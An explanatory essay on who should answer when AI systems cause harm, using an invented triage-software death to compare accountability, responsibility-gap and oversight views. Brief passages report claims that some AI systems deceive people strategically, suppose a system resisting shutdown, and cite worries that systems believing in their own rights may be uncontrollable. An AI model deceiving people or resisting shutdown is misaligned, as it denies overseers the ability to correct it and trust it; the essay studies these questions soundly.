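# Must a human answer for a machine's decisions?

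## What it means to be responsible for a machine's decision

Philosophers, lawyers and engineers study who should answer when a computer system makes or shapes a decision and someone is harmed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes judges in several US states who consult risk scores when they sentence offenders or grant parole, and public offices in a number of countries that issue loans, benefits and tax decisions largely by computer. Views range from the claim that a human must always answer to the claim that a machine one day could. Writers also disagree about whether responsibility depends on the machine's inner states, meaning any consciousness, feeling, understanding or intention it may have.

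An invented case makes the positions easier to compare. A patient comes to a hospital's emergency department at night, and triage software trained on earlier patients' records wrongly ranks the patient as low priority. A nurse must approve every ranking before it takes effect, and approves this one. The patient waits and dies of a condition that prompt treatment would probably have cured. The candidates for responsibility are the nurse, who approved the ranking; the hospital's IT staff, who installed the software and chose its settings; the hospital board, which bought it and decided how many nurses would work the shift; the vendor, which built, tested and sold it; and the software itself, which produced the ranking.

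### What "responsible" can mean

"Responsible" can mean several things, and in the triage case a person can be responsible in one sense but not another. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a handbook on AI law and ethics, uses a laboratory accident to distinguish three of these senses. A scientist is handling a glass tube of toxins when a fly gets into her eye. She stumbles, the tube breaks and her colleagues die. She is causally responsible because she played a part in the events that led to the deaths, but few people would blame her. If she instead belonged to a terrorist group and dropped the tube on purpose, she would also be morally responsible, meaning that it would be fair to blame her. In both versions she has role responsibility, which consists of the duties that come with her job, such as checking the tubes for cracks.

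All five candidates in the triage case, including the software, are causally responsible, so causal responsibility does little to show which of them is morally responsible. Moral responsibility requires some causal link, but the chapter's notion of that link is broad enough to include a person who gives an order that someone else carries out. A board that told its nurses to follow the software unless a doctor objected would be in a similar position.

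Role responsibility exists before anything goes wrong. The nurse has a duty to assess patients, the IT staff to keep the settings right, the board to buy safe equipment and staff it properly, and the vendor to test and to warn. Someone who neglects such a duty may be to blame if harm follows. In everyday English, "moral responsibility" can also mean a duty, as in "the vendor has a moral responsibility to test its software", which blames nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets that usage aside and uses the term for whether a person stands in the right relation to her own conduct for others to hold her responsible for it.

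A person can be a fair target of blame without having to be punished, and philosophers disagree about what makes a target fair. Moritz Schlick, writing in 1930, thought responsibility depended only on whose future conduct a reward or punishment would change. On that view, the family should look for whoever would run the triage desk better after being blamed. R. Jay Wallace objects that blame is directed at an individual for a past wrong, whereas a policy of useful incentives covers anyone it might influence. Such a policy could even recommend treating someone as guilty when everyone knows they are innocent. The objection matters here because a hospital may find it useful to blame a nurse who doesn't deserve it, in order to make staff more vigilant on the next shift.

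A hospital can be obliged to account for its conduct before anyone has established that it did wrong. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For the hospital, the forum might be a coroner or an inspectorate. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies a very similar definition to AI and concludes that too many current systems fail it, because people cannot question them, discuss their conduct with them or sanction them. A program that printed reasons for its ranking on request would meet part of the test, but it is much less clear what would count as sanctioning it.

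*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a related idea called strict moral answerability. On this view, a person who had the opportunity to take precautions owes others her reasons, whether or not she was at fault. The board would then owe the family an explanation even if every decision it made was sensible.

Liability is the legal duty to pay for a harm, with or without fault. A legislature can make a vendor compensate the family for defective software even if nobody at the company was to blame, so a verdict on liability may not settle whether anyone is morally responsible.

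Writers use the terms "responsibility" and "accountability" differently. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) treats both responsibility and liability as parts of accountability, while *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) reports that views differ widely on how accountability relates to responsibility. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders would hold some programs accountable but not responsible, and would modify or delete the bad ones. That is not accountability by Bovens's definition, because the program has not explained anything to anyone.

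### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually name two conditions for blaming a person for an outcome. The control condition is that she could influence the outcome, and the knowledge condition is that she knew, or should have known, what might happen. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) presents these conditions as individually necessary and jointly sufficient.

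The first question is how much control each party had. If the nurse has forty seconds for each patient and needs a doctor's signature to change a ranking, and no doctor is free, she can choose whether to press the button but has no realistic way to get this patient treated sooner. The vendor had great influence over how the software ranks patients in general, but none over this ranking on this night. One of the main disputes is whether such earlier influence is enough for responsibility. Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow hold that a person must still be able to steer a process after it has begun. Since nobody can steer a self-learning system in that way, they conclude that its use can open a responsibility gap. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility gaps*, describes such a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories can assign and how much strong intuitions suggest there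 should be. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues instead that people who knowingly start a risky process are responsible for the risk, even if they can no longer stop the process.

The knowledge condition is hard to pin down. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. To be blameworthy, John may need to be aware of what he is doing, what makes it wrong, what it could lead to, and that he could do something else. Philosophers disagree about how specific his awareness of the consequences must be. Some require the thought that Mary might break her arm, while others require only the thought that someone might get hurt.

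That disagreement matters in the triage case. The board and the vendor could both expect the software to misjudge some patients, because no triage method is free of error, but neither could have known that it would misjudge this one. If blame requires a belief about this particular patient, they may have an excuse. If the general belief that some patients will be misjudged is enough, ignorance does not excuse them, though they may still argue that the risk was worth taking.

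Ignorance does not always excuse a person, either. If John threw away the operating booklet unread, or walked past a sign that warned what the button does, most philosophers think his ignorance leaves him open to blame. Role responsibility helps to explain why. A driver has a duty to know what a red light means, and a nurse who uses triage software plausibly has a duty to know which patients it handles badly, if the vendor has told the hospital. Michael Zimmerman argues that if blame always requires awareness, John is to blame for discarding the booklet only if he knew at the time that he was doing wrong, and the same requirement applies to any earlier ignorance. Applied strictly, this argument would excuse many people whom almost everyone blames, which its critics take as a reason to loosen the awareness requirement.

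Real accidents make both conditions hard to apply. Over two years in the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for cancer patients, massively overdosed six people and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims about reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports. One operator testified that she had grown used to the machine's cryptic error messages, most of which did not concern patient safety. She tended to ignore them, so she failed to notice when the machine was about to overdose a patient. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person.

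Philosophers speak of a problem of many hands when several people could have acted differently and nobody can say with confidence how much each of them contributed. All of them could still be to blame, and the uncertainty about their shares does not support the claim that nobody is.

### Gates and switches

The nurse in the triage case is what engineers and lawyers call a "human in the loop". The phrase now covers arrangements as different as a person who labels training data and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the metaphor with a causal test of what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision can take effect, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If the process delivers its decision by default, but the person could prevent or change it, she is on the loop and works as a switch.

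On a widely used scale of automation, the move from requiring approval to allowing a veto is a single step like any other, even though it changes what happens when the human does nothing. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves, so it does not act if the human is silent. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and goes ahead if no veto comes.

By this test the triage nurse is a gate, even though she approves hundreds of rankings a week without a second thought, because Baum and Laux count any mandatory sign-off as a gate, however routine. If the hospital changed the settings so that rankings took effect at once and the nurse could only move patients afterwards, she would become a switch. Whether she is a gate also depends on what counts as the decision. The software scores every arrival without her help, so she is a gate for the patient's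 place in the queue but not for the score.

People on the loop can intervene during operation, afterwards or in advance. A senior nurse who watches the queue on a screen and moves a patient up intervenes during operation. A quality team intervenes afterwards when it reads last week's rankings, finds that breathless elderly patients were ranked too low and has the thresholds changed, which helps next week's patients but not last week's. Clinicians intervene in advance when they set a rule, before the software runs, that it may never rank chest pain as low priority. This differs from ordinary design because they can inspect the results in their own hospital and revise the rule. The timing of an intervention depends more on the order of events than on how much time has passed. If the hospital held back a batch of rankings for an hour so that someone could check them, the check would still count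 as intervention during operation, because it would come before any ranking took effect.

Both the vendor and the hospital can act in advance or afterwards. Under the European Union's AI Act, the vendor is the "provider", which develops a system or puts it on the market, and the hospital is the "deployer", which uses it.

Intervening in advance matters most with AI agents, systems that plan and carry out many steps by themselves. Baum and colleagues imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour, drafts replies and declines meetings. If she approved every action, she would lose the time she hoped to save. Yet even if each refusal is reasonable, a week of them can add up to something she would reject. For instance, the agent might turn most students away because they tend to ask at short notice. Baum and colleagues propose that she write down beforehand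 the agent's purposes, its limits, the commitments it must respect and when it must hand a matter back to her. She would then inspect the record and revise the instructions.

Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system consciously and intervene when necessary, so as to reduce its risks substantially. The AI Act makes effective oversight of high-risk systems a legal duty. A gate or a switch alone does not provide such oversight. A nurse who clicks "approve" on every ranking satisfies the causal test, since nothing happens without her click. But she approves wrong rankings as readily as right ones, so patients are no safer than they would be without the button.

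One person can be both gate and overseer, but the roles conflict. The nurse who has to keep the queue moving is part of the process she is supposed to judge from outside, and she is exposed to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Baum and Laux describe a deeper influence on an intensive-care clinician who has worked with a warning system for so long that her own sense of which patients are in danger now follows its predictions. Even when she overrides the system, her judgement is not fully independent of it. They suggest adding a separate reviewer who looks at patterns across many decisions, and screens that show where the operator's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

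A nurse who must approve each ranking before it takes effect is a cause of every ranking that does. To have the control that blame requires, the nurse also needs enough time and information to judge the ranking, and the authority to refuse it.

### Machines as agents and as patients

People often confuse two questions about the software's inner states. One is whether a machine could be a moral agent, a being that can act rightly or wrongly and be held responsible for it. The other is whether it could be a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally. A being can be a moral patient without being a moral agent. Dogs, for example, feel pain and pleasure, but nobody holds them morally responsible for knocking over a vase. If triage software turned out to be capable of suffering, the hospital would have reason to care how it treated the software, but that would not settle who was to blame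 for the ranking.

Whether agency requires patienthood is more controversial. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that it does, at least for responsible agents, because blame has no point unless it can affect its target. Current machines cannot be affected in the relevant way, the paper argues, so holding them responsible would be absurd. Floridi and Sanders, by contrast, count a system as an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptive when described at a suitable level, which requires no feeling.

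Even if a machine were a moral agent, humans could still share the blame for what it did. When one person orders a killing and another carries it out, both can be to blame. Likewise, a board that put a morally competent machine on the triage desk could share the blame for what the machine did.

### Three readings of "must"

"Responsibility must rest with a human" can mean three different things. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) comes close to saying all three.

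On the first reading, responsibility always rests with a human, whatever anyone arranges. UNESCO's text states that an AI system "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". The philosopher Deborah Johnson supports a view of this kind by arguing that computers would do nothing unless people designed, installed and started them and supplied them with input. What computers do therefore remains tied to the intentions of the people who make and use them.

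On the second reading, whenever a machine causes harm, some human can fairly be blamed, because someone meets the conditions of control and knowledge. The nearest passage in UNESCO's text makes responsibility and liability attributable to the people and organisations involved, according to their role in the system's life. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* defends the weaker claim that someone can usually be fairly blamed, but that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

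On the third reading, institutions should ensure that a human answers for the machine's decisions. UNESCO asks states to ensure that it is always possible to attribute responsibility to "physical persons or to existing legal entities". A company is a legal entity, so even this demand does not strictly require a human to answer. The same document calls for humans to make the final decision in matters of life and death, and the nurse's click would formally meet that requirement.

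A single harm that nobody could have foreseen or prevented would refute the claim that some human can always fairly take the blame. It would not refute the demand that institutions arrange for someone to answer, and might well strengthen it, since there may otherwise be nobody to answer for such a harm. But these arrangements can also assign blame unfairly. If a hospital's policy makes the approving nurse responsible for every ranking, the hospital can always tell the family who is responsible. Whether it is fair to blame her still depends on how long she had to review the ranking, what the screen showed her, and whether anyone would have listened had she refused to approve it.

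## The view that a human must answer whatever the machine is

Some writers hold that a person would have to answer for the triage software's ranking whether or not the software was conscious, so its consciousness makes no difference to the dead patient's family. The computer scientist Virginia Dignum put this view briefly in a letter to the Guardian, published on 6 January 2026 with letters from two other readers under the title *AI Consciousness is a Red Herring in the Safety Debate* (Dignum, Robinson and Skidmore, 2026). She was responding to Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who had warned in an interview with the paper against granting AI systems rights. Dignum calls consciousness irrelevant to legal status and says that regulation should identify which humans are accountable. If a system resisted being shut down, she would look for the cause in its design rather than take this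 as a sign of awareness.

According to Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution*, the Guardian also ran an editorial that dismissed legal personhood as an "ill-advised debate". On 13 January the paper printed a reply to Dignum, *The Governance of AI Matters More Than Its 'Personhood'* (The Guardian, 2026). Its writer agrees with her that consciousness is irrelevant, but asks what kind of accountability would suit systems that increasingly act as independent economic agents. The writer adds that some systems already deceive people strategically, and that a framework of rights and duties might give them less reason to.

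### The argument in full

Dignum's letter is short, but other writers have supplied much of what a longer defence would need. Put together, the argument has three premises:

1. Governing a technology requires someone who can explain what happened, bear a sanction and repair the damage.
2. Whatever influence a machine has runs through people's choices to design and deploy it.
3. Nobody can now settle whether a machine is conscious.

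On this view, people must answer for what machines do and keep the power to stop them. "Answer" here means being accountable, so the argument doesn't depend on somebody always being to blame.

### Explanation, sanction and repair

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues in *How do we hold AI itself accountable?* (2018) that a machine cannot answer for its decisions because no penalty a court can impose will matter to it. In her account, law keeps order by making the penalties for wrongdoing clear. A programmer can easily write a program that prints "Don't put me in jail!", but cannot give it a person's aversion to losing social standing and years of a short life.

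This reason fits poorly with a view on which inner states are irrelevant, since whether a punishment matters to a machine seems to depend on its inner states. A defender can reply that the test is whether the prospect of a sanction changes the machine's conduct, which people can observe without knowing whether it feels anything. But some machines may pass that test, since penalties can change what a machine does, at least during training. Sileno and Zurek (2023), in *Between Hammer and Terminator*, also require that whoever takes the blame be susceptible to it, so that blame can guide behaviour. Yet they point out that reinforcement learning, which trains a system with rewards and penalties, already uses very simplified counterparts of pleasure and pain.

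The premise that a machine can't repair the harm it causes is stronger. After the patient's death, the vendor's engineers would have to retrain the triage software, and someone with money would have to compensate the family. The software owns nothing and has no authority over the hospital. But people made these arrangements, and a legislature could change some of them, for instance by letting a machine hold funds. So the premise describes present machines and law well, but it doesn't prove that a machine could never answer for its decisions.

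The premise also does not require one person to do everything. Sileno and Zurek distinguish between those who cause an action, those who justify it and those who take the blame. In their example of a company, employees may break the law, auditors check the company's procedures, accountants keep records for any later investigation, and the company, or sometimes its executives, is liable. A hospital could divide the work similarly. Its IT staff and the vendor would reconstruct how the software reached its ranking, and the board would justify using the software and pay the family. Sileno and Zurek "firmly believe" that humans are ultimately responsible, but they state this as a starting position and do not argue for it.

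### The choices behind the machine

Bryson would hold accountable whoever chooses to let a system operate autonomously. If the system breaks the law, she thinks that person should pay the fine or go to jail. To make this workable, she recommends that developers document how they built and trained the system, and that the system log its decisions and the information it had at the time. Investigators could then use the logs as they use a company's books. Bryson thinks this would make people who use AI easier to hold to account than people in ordinary organisations. That may be optimistic for the triage case. A log could show that the software received a normal heart rate and gave the patient a low score, but not whether the board should have known that the software handled such patients badly.

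Even a machine that applies moral standards depends on people to choose them. Sileno and Zurek distinguish the standards a system uses to evaluate actions from the process of deciding what those standards should be. For example, triage software could weigh a small chance of sudden death against a large chance of prolonged pain, but its designers would decide how much each should count. The designers would remain responsible for that policy even if they never saw a patient.

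It is less clear that these human choices keep the machine from answering too. An employee's influence at work also depends on a manager's choice to hire her, and she still answers for what she does. The premise about design and deployment shows that people are always involved, but the claim that only people can answer rests on the machine's inability to bear a sanction or repair the damage.

The reply in the Guardian challenges the same premise. Suppose a company leaves a purchasing agent running for a year, and it makes thousands of contracts that no employee reads. Somebody switched it on and could have switched it off, so its influence still depends on human choices. But those choices explain little about any particular contract, and the person who made them may be unable to explain it either. The defender's best answer is that the company has chosen not to know, and should have to answer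 for that choice too.

### The 1979 slide

A much-shared page attributed to IBM is stricter. Its first sentence is "A computer can never be held accountable", and its second concludes that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. The evidence for its origin is thin. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traces the image to a Twitter post of February 2017, whose author said it came from an internal IBM training in 1979. That person later reported that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times without finding the page, although branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived.

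*AI decision-making*, an article by Bonderud on IBM's own website, credits the quotation to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979". The article adds no independent evidence, so the attribution still depends on one photograph and the word of the person who posted it. The photographed page may well be genuine, but citing it as IBM policy isn't justified.

The slide's argument is missing a premise. A computer's inability to answer for a decision rules out its making that decision only if whoever decides must also be the one who answers. Bryson rejects that premise. She would let a machine decide as long as an identifiable person answers for having let it. In the hospital, the slide's rule might forbid the software to rank patients at all, whereas Bryson would allow the rankings and ask who had authorised them.

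### Doubt about consciousness

Tom McClelland, a philosopher at Cambridge, defends the premise that nobody can settle whether a machine is conscious. SciTechDaily's *We May Never Know if AI Is Conscious, Says Cambridge Philosopher* reports his view that both main camps go far beyond the evidence. Believers assume any system with the right functional organisation would be conscious, even if it ran on silicon chips. Sceptics assume consciousness depends on biological processes in a living body. No deep explanation of consciousness supports either assumption, and McClelland thinks a workable test is at best "an intellectual revolution away".

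Others want to set aside the question of whether machines are conscious for different reasons. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on responsible AI, told an IBM interviewer that outsiders can test intelligence but not consciousness, and that what affects users is whether they perceive a system as conscious. Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, argue that no experiment could end the dispute, because someone must always interpret the result in light of values. They conclude that society should deliberately choose not to treat AI as conscious, in order to protect human rights and dignity. They also state flatly that the machine feels nothing, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the debate can never be settled.

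The premise that we do not know whether the machine is conscious is meant to persuade people who think consciousness affects who must answer. It may seem unnecessary to anyone who thinks consciousness is irrelevant. Even someone who would hold a conscious machine responsible cannot know that this machine is conscious. A coroner has to decide this year whom to question about the patient's death, and cannot wait for a theory of consciousness that may never come.

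The premise does not show that people may treat machines however they like. McClelland says we should take care not to harm a sentient machine if we make one by accident, though he also warns against lavishing concern on "what's effectively a toaster" while harming beings that are certainly conscious. Naaman and Pasquale fear that any concession would lead to rights for AI, and that protecting machine speech, for example, would let software drown out human speakers. Their argument is about rights, and a hospital could treat its software as a moral patient and still send a human to answer the family's questions.

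### Keeping the power to stop

Whoever answers for a machine must repair the harm it does, and so needs enough power over it to stop it from doing the same harm again. If the board explained the death and paid compensation but could not switch the software off, the board might soon have to explain another death.

A machine's inner states might still affect how hard it is to keep the power to stop it. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, denies that AI can be conscious, but he worries about systems that believe they may be. The Los Angeles Times' *Can AI bots become conscious?* (2026) quotes him warning that controlling a system convinced of its own rights "may well be impossible". He was criticising Anthropic, which Microsoft treats as a competitor and also pays large sums as a customer, so his interest in the matter is partly commercial. If he is right, developers have a practical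 reason to care what a system believes about itself, even though those beliefs would not change who is accountable for it. Finding out whether people can in fact stop advanced systems requires experiments.

### What companies show

Companies are the obvious precedent for Dignum's claim about legal status. A company can own property, make contracts and pay damages, and hardly anyone thinks it must be conscious to do so. *Beyond Personhood* traces legal personhood from Roman law through corporations and trusts to parts of the natural environment, and argues that it has served practical goals of governance without reflecting moral agency. New Zealand, for instance, has made the Whanganui river a legal person without requiring proof that it has a mind.

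The corporate precedent supports the claim that inner states are irrelevant to legal status, but not the claim that only humans can answer, because companies aren't human and they answer in law. It may even support the opposing view, since if a company needs no mind to have legal duties, lacking a mind can't be the reason to deny them to a machine.

Bryson responds that a company's legal personality works only to the extent that real people with real control over the company suffer when it does wrong. A fine reduces the owners' wealth, directors may lose their jobs in a scandal, and both groups can change what the company does next. A machine with legal personality would have no such people inside it. Its developers might fill that role, but then the law could address them directly.

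This is a good reason not to treat a machine like a company, but it complicates the original claim. Fines do not always reach the people who made the decision, because a company can go bankrupt and its directors can leave before the harm comes to light. By Bryson's standard, the law fails to hold such a company to account even though a legal person formally answers. The defensible version of the view is that either a human must answer or an organisation must, provided that sanctions against it reach the humans who control it.

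### Moral outsourcing

In 2018 the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury coined the phrase "moral outsourcing" to describe how companies use humanising language about AI to shift responsibility for what their technology does. A vendor that says its system "misjudged" a patient, for example, blames the system instead of itself. Chowdhury fears that legal personhood would turn this language into a legal defence. An employer may escape liability when an employee acts outside the scope of her job, and an AI company could similarly argue that its "employee" had gone rogue. Chowdhury cites the lawsuit against Character Technologies brought by the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who became attached to one of the company's chatbots and killed himself. If the chatbot were a legal person, the company could try to argue that it had acted outside its safety limits. This scenario is hypothetical, but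 it is plausible that a company would have an incentive to make that argument.

Other critics make similar charges. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, the philosopher Jan Wasserziehr objects to public figures who imply that AI is responsible for its output, and finds humanising language throughout the field, from "learning" to "hallucinating". The investor Roger McNamee told the Los Angeles Times that AI companies are trying to avoid accountability when they say that agents "scheme" or go "rogue". In *Personifying AI Harms People and Protects Companies*, Fernando (2026) warns that a claim of consciousness could become a company's "ultimate shield" against scrutiny and liability. He adds that researchers can find an internal representation of fear in a model without the model being afraid, just as a conversation about Paris may activate representations of food without making the model hungry.

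These warnings give institutions a reason not to accept "the machine did it" as an answer. They are weaker evidence about machines, because a claim that suits a company may still be true. Plain mechanical language can also shift blame. A vendor that insists its software is "only a tool" may be preparing to say the nurse misused it.

### The triage case

In the triage case, this view rules out the software and leaves the nurse, the IT staff, the board and the vendor as those who might answer. No discovery about the software's inner states would change that. Even if the software displayed an apology to the family and somehow meant it, the family would still need someone to explain the ranking, compensate them and make sure the next patient was safer.

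The view is less helpful in deciding which human should answer. A hospital could seem to satisfy it by naming the nurse who approved the ranking, but she can explain only what she saw on the screen. The hospital could dismiss her, but she cannot change the thresholds, retrain the software or take it out of service. Whoever answers must explain the decision, bear a sanction, repair the damage and be able to stop the system, which requires more authority than she has.

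The board fits that description better. It chose to let the software order the queue, it can stop using it tonight, and it has money to compensate the family. The vendor should answer alongside the board, because only the vendor can correct the model and warn every other hospital that uses it. On this view, both owe the family an explanation and a remedy, even if neither was at fault.

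## The view that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed

After the board and the vendor have explained the patient's death and paid compensation, the family may still want to know who was to blame. Some philosophers think that sometimes nobody is. Andreas Matthias named this idea and gave it an influential defence in *The responsibility gap* (2004).

### Matthias's argument from control

Matthias starts from the control condition, in which he includes knowledge of the relevant facts. With ordinary machines, the operating manual shows who has control. It specifies how the machine will respond to whatever the operator does, so she can predict the results and choose accordingly. When she uses the machine as the manual directs, she accepts responsibility for what follows. If the machine does something the manual doesn't provide for, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. Matthias applies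 the rule even to candles, whose "manual" is what everyone knows about them. Someone who burns down her house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

Sometimes nobody has control over what a machine does. Matthias imagines a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth. Radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. In his view, nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost, as it does with other accidents that are nobody's fault.

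He then supposes that the vehicle can learn. After crossing a stretch of ground, it stores a picture of the terrain and an estimate of how hard the crossing was. It later uses that estimate to decide whether to drive around ground that looks similar. The vehicle falls into a hole again, but the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound, since similar ground usually looks similar, and that she implemented it correctly. The vehicle also relied on information it had collected after landing, which was not part of her program, and the operator could not have learned from any manual what the vehicle would do with that information.

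A machine that learns by trial and error will make mistakes even when it works as intended. Matthias describes lifts in an office tower that adapt to the traffic in the building. If there is a week-long conference on the 34th floor, idle lifts should wait there until it ends. One day the system leaves an executive waiting on that floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible for it. He does not think good statistics change this, because a high success rate does not rule out a particular error.

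He does allow one exception, which is that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual failed to warn of their dangers, although there may have been no safer system to sell. This concedes more than he suggests, because it separates responsibility for a particular wait from responsibility for putting the system into use. The triage vendor and the hospital board each made a decision about putting a system into use.

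How well the argument fits the triage software depends on when the software learned. If it stopped learning before the vendor sold it, the vendor could have tested the same version that ranked the patient. Matthias would reply that even then nobody can tell from a neural network's internal numbers what it has learned, so developers have to infer it from test cases. If the software kept adjusting to the hospital's patients, the version in use that night may never have been tested. Control therefore comes in degrees, and Matthias describes programmers losing it gradually.

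### Two of Matthias's footnotes

In a footnote, Matthias declines to discuss whether artificial intelligence is "real" intelligence, calling the question irrelevant because the responsibility gap "concerns the human part of the human–machine relationship". His argument depends on people being unable to predict or control the machine's behaviour, whether or not the machine understands anything. He and Dignum therefore agree that the machine's inner states don't matter, but she concludes that regulators should identify the accountable humans, while he concludes that there may be no human whom it is fair to blame. Both could be right, because accountability and blame are different. But Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, and his argument is weaker for liability, which doesn't require fault.

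In the other footnote, Matthias discusses a system that looks for lung cancer in images of biopsy samples. It is meant for places without an experienced pathologist, and its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also meant more false alarms. Matthias rejects the "trivial solution" of having an expert verify every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, because if an expert were available for every machine, nobody would need the machine.

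The objection doesn't apply directly to the triage desk, which has a nurse, but it still raises a difficulty. If she examined each patient thoroughly enough to vouch for the ranking, she would be doing the triage herself, and the hospital would save little of her time. If she only glances at the screen, she has little control over whether the ranking is right. Matthias overstates the point, however. A hospital might want both the software and the nurse because they make different mistakes, as it might want two doctors to read the same scan. Checking every output could make patients safer even though it would remove the saving in labour.

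### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would be charged with war crimes, so Sparrow asks who should be charged when there is no pilot.

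The programmers can fairly be blamed if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyers that the system might attack the wrong targets, whoever sent it into battle anyway accepted that risk. More importantly, Sparrow argues, an autonomous system can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

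Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts the comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable. He thinks it fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence but do not determine what it does. He also rules out holding the machine responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.

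He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders don't fully control them, but don't understand the morality of what they do well enough to answer for it. This problem remains even when the child is reliable. Sending a child assassin might be a surer way to kill a particular enemy than dropping a bomb from a great height, but if the child killed someone else, it would still be unclear who was responsible.

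Sparrow adds a moral premise that Matthias doesn't use, that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that respect for enemies requires at least this, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He doesn't think an occasional accident with nobody to blame makes a weapon unethical, but he thinks a weapon is unethical if it typically leaves nobody to blame. He concludes that armies should not deploy such weapons, whereas Matthias thinks society can't do without learning machines and must live with the responsibility gap until it finds a way to deal with it.

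Sparrow's argument depends on a strong kind of autonomy, in which a machine acts on internal states that work like beliefs and desires. He says the autonomous weapons of his own day are still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. Triage software that turns a patient's record into a score is closer to those weapons than to his imagined aircraft. By his standard, the hospital board that put the software into use probably remains responsible. Matthias's argument from unpredictability would give the board a better excuse.

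Sparrow also doubts that human approval will solve the problem for long. Combat is getting too fast for people to approve each attack, and an enemy can cut the communication links that approval requires. Even when a person makes the final decision, she may depend on a machine for information. He describes fighter pilots whose computers interpret sensor data and label each nearby aircraft on a display as a friend or an enemy. If a pilot fires on a mislabeled aircraft, it is unclear that the pilot is to blame. The triage nurse is in much the same position when her screen lists a patient as able to wait.

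### Wanting to punish someone

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher separates the question of who pays from that of who deserves punishment. He thinks the law can deal with compensation fairly easily, either by making companies liable without fault or by having an insurance fund pay the victims. Neither measure would satisfy people who want to see a guilty person suffer for what happened.

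Danaher cites evidence that this desire is deeply ingrained. People tend to see an agent behind events even when there is none. Every known society punishes, and in experiments people will punish those who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off. Studies by Carlsmith and Darley suggest that people base punishment on how wrong the act was and how blameworthy the offender was, and that some who say they favour deterrence don't follow it in practice. As robots cause more harm, Danaher expects people to look for someone to punish. But he thinks such punishment is fitting only for someone who intended the harm, was reckless about it or was grossly negligent. Robots lack the necessary mental capacities, and their makers will often meet none of these conditions. Any blame the makers do deserve may be small and spread over a large team.

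Someone who believes in retribution can object that there is no gap, since nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. Danaher accepts the point. The gap he describes is between the punishment people want and what their own moral principles allow. He worries that they may try to close it by finding a scapegoat, or may lose faith in the law and turn to vigilantism. He also sees an opportunity for reformers who want the law to focus on reducing harm.

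In the hospital, the nurse is the obvious scapegoat, because the record shows that she approved the ranking. Blaming senior managers instead, as armies blame commanders, would not necessarily be fairer. Danaher recalls the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the Allies executed for crimes his troops committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about the crimes. Under a rule that strict, a board member could always be punished, whether or not she deserved it.

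*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) argues against trusting the intuitions behind Danaher's argument. It classes them as deontological, meaning roughly that they concern what is right apart from the consequences. If the argument succeeds, the family's wish to see someone punished is not evidence that a punishment is missing. The nurse would still need protection from being scapegoated by the hospital, because that danger exists whenever people want to punish someone, whether or not they are justified.

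Danaher later argued that a responsibility gap can be welcome. The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* reports his example of doctors who had to allocate ventilators early in the Covid-19 pandemic. When two patients have nearly equal claims, either choice can leave a moral stain on the person who makes it, and an algorithm might spare the doctors that. Matthias replied that letting AI decide is worse than rolling dice, because its decisions rest on values that nobody can see. Even if Danaher is right about ventilators, his defence doesn't apply to the invented case. The software there ranked a patient wrongly rather than choosing between two equally strong claims, and nobody benefits from being unable to say whose mistake that was.

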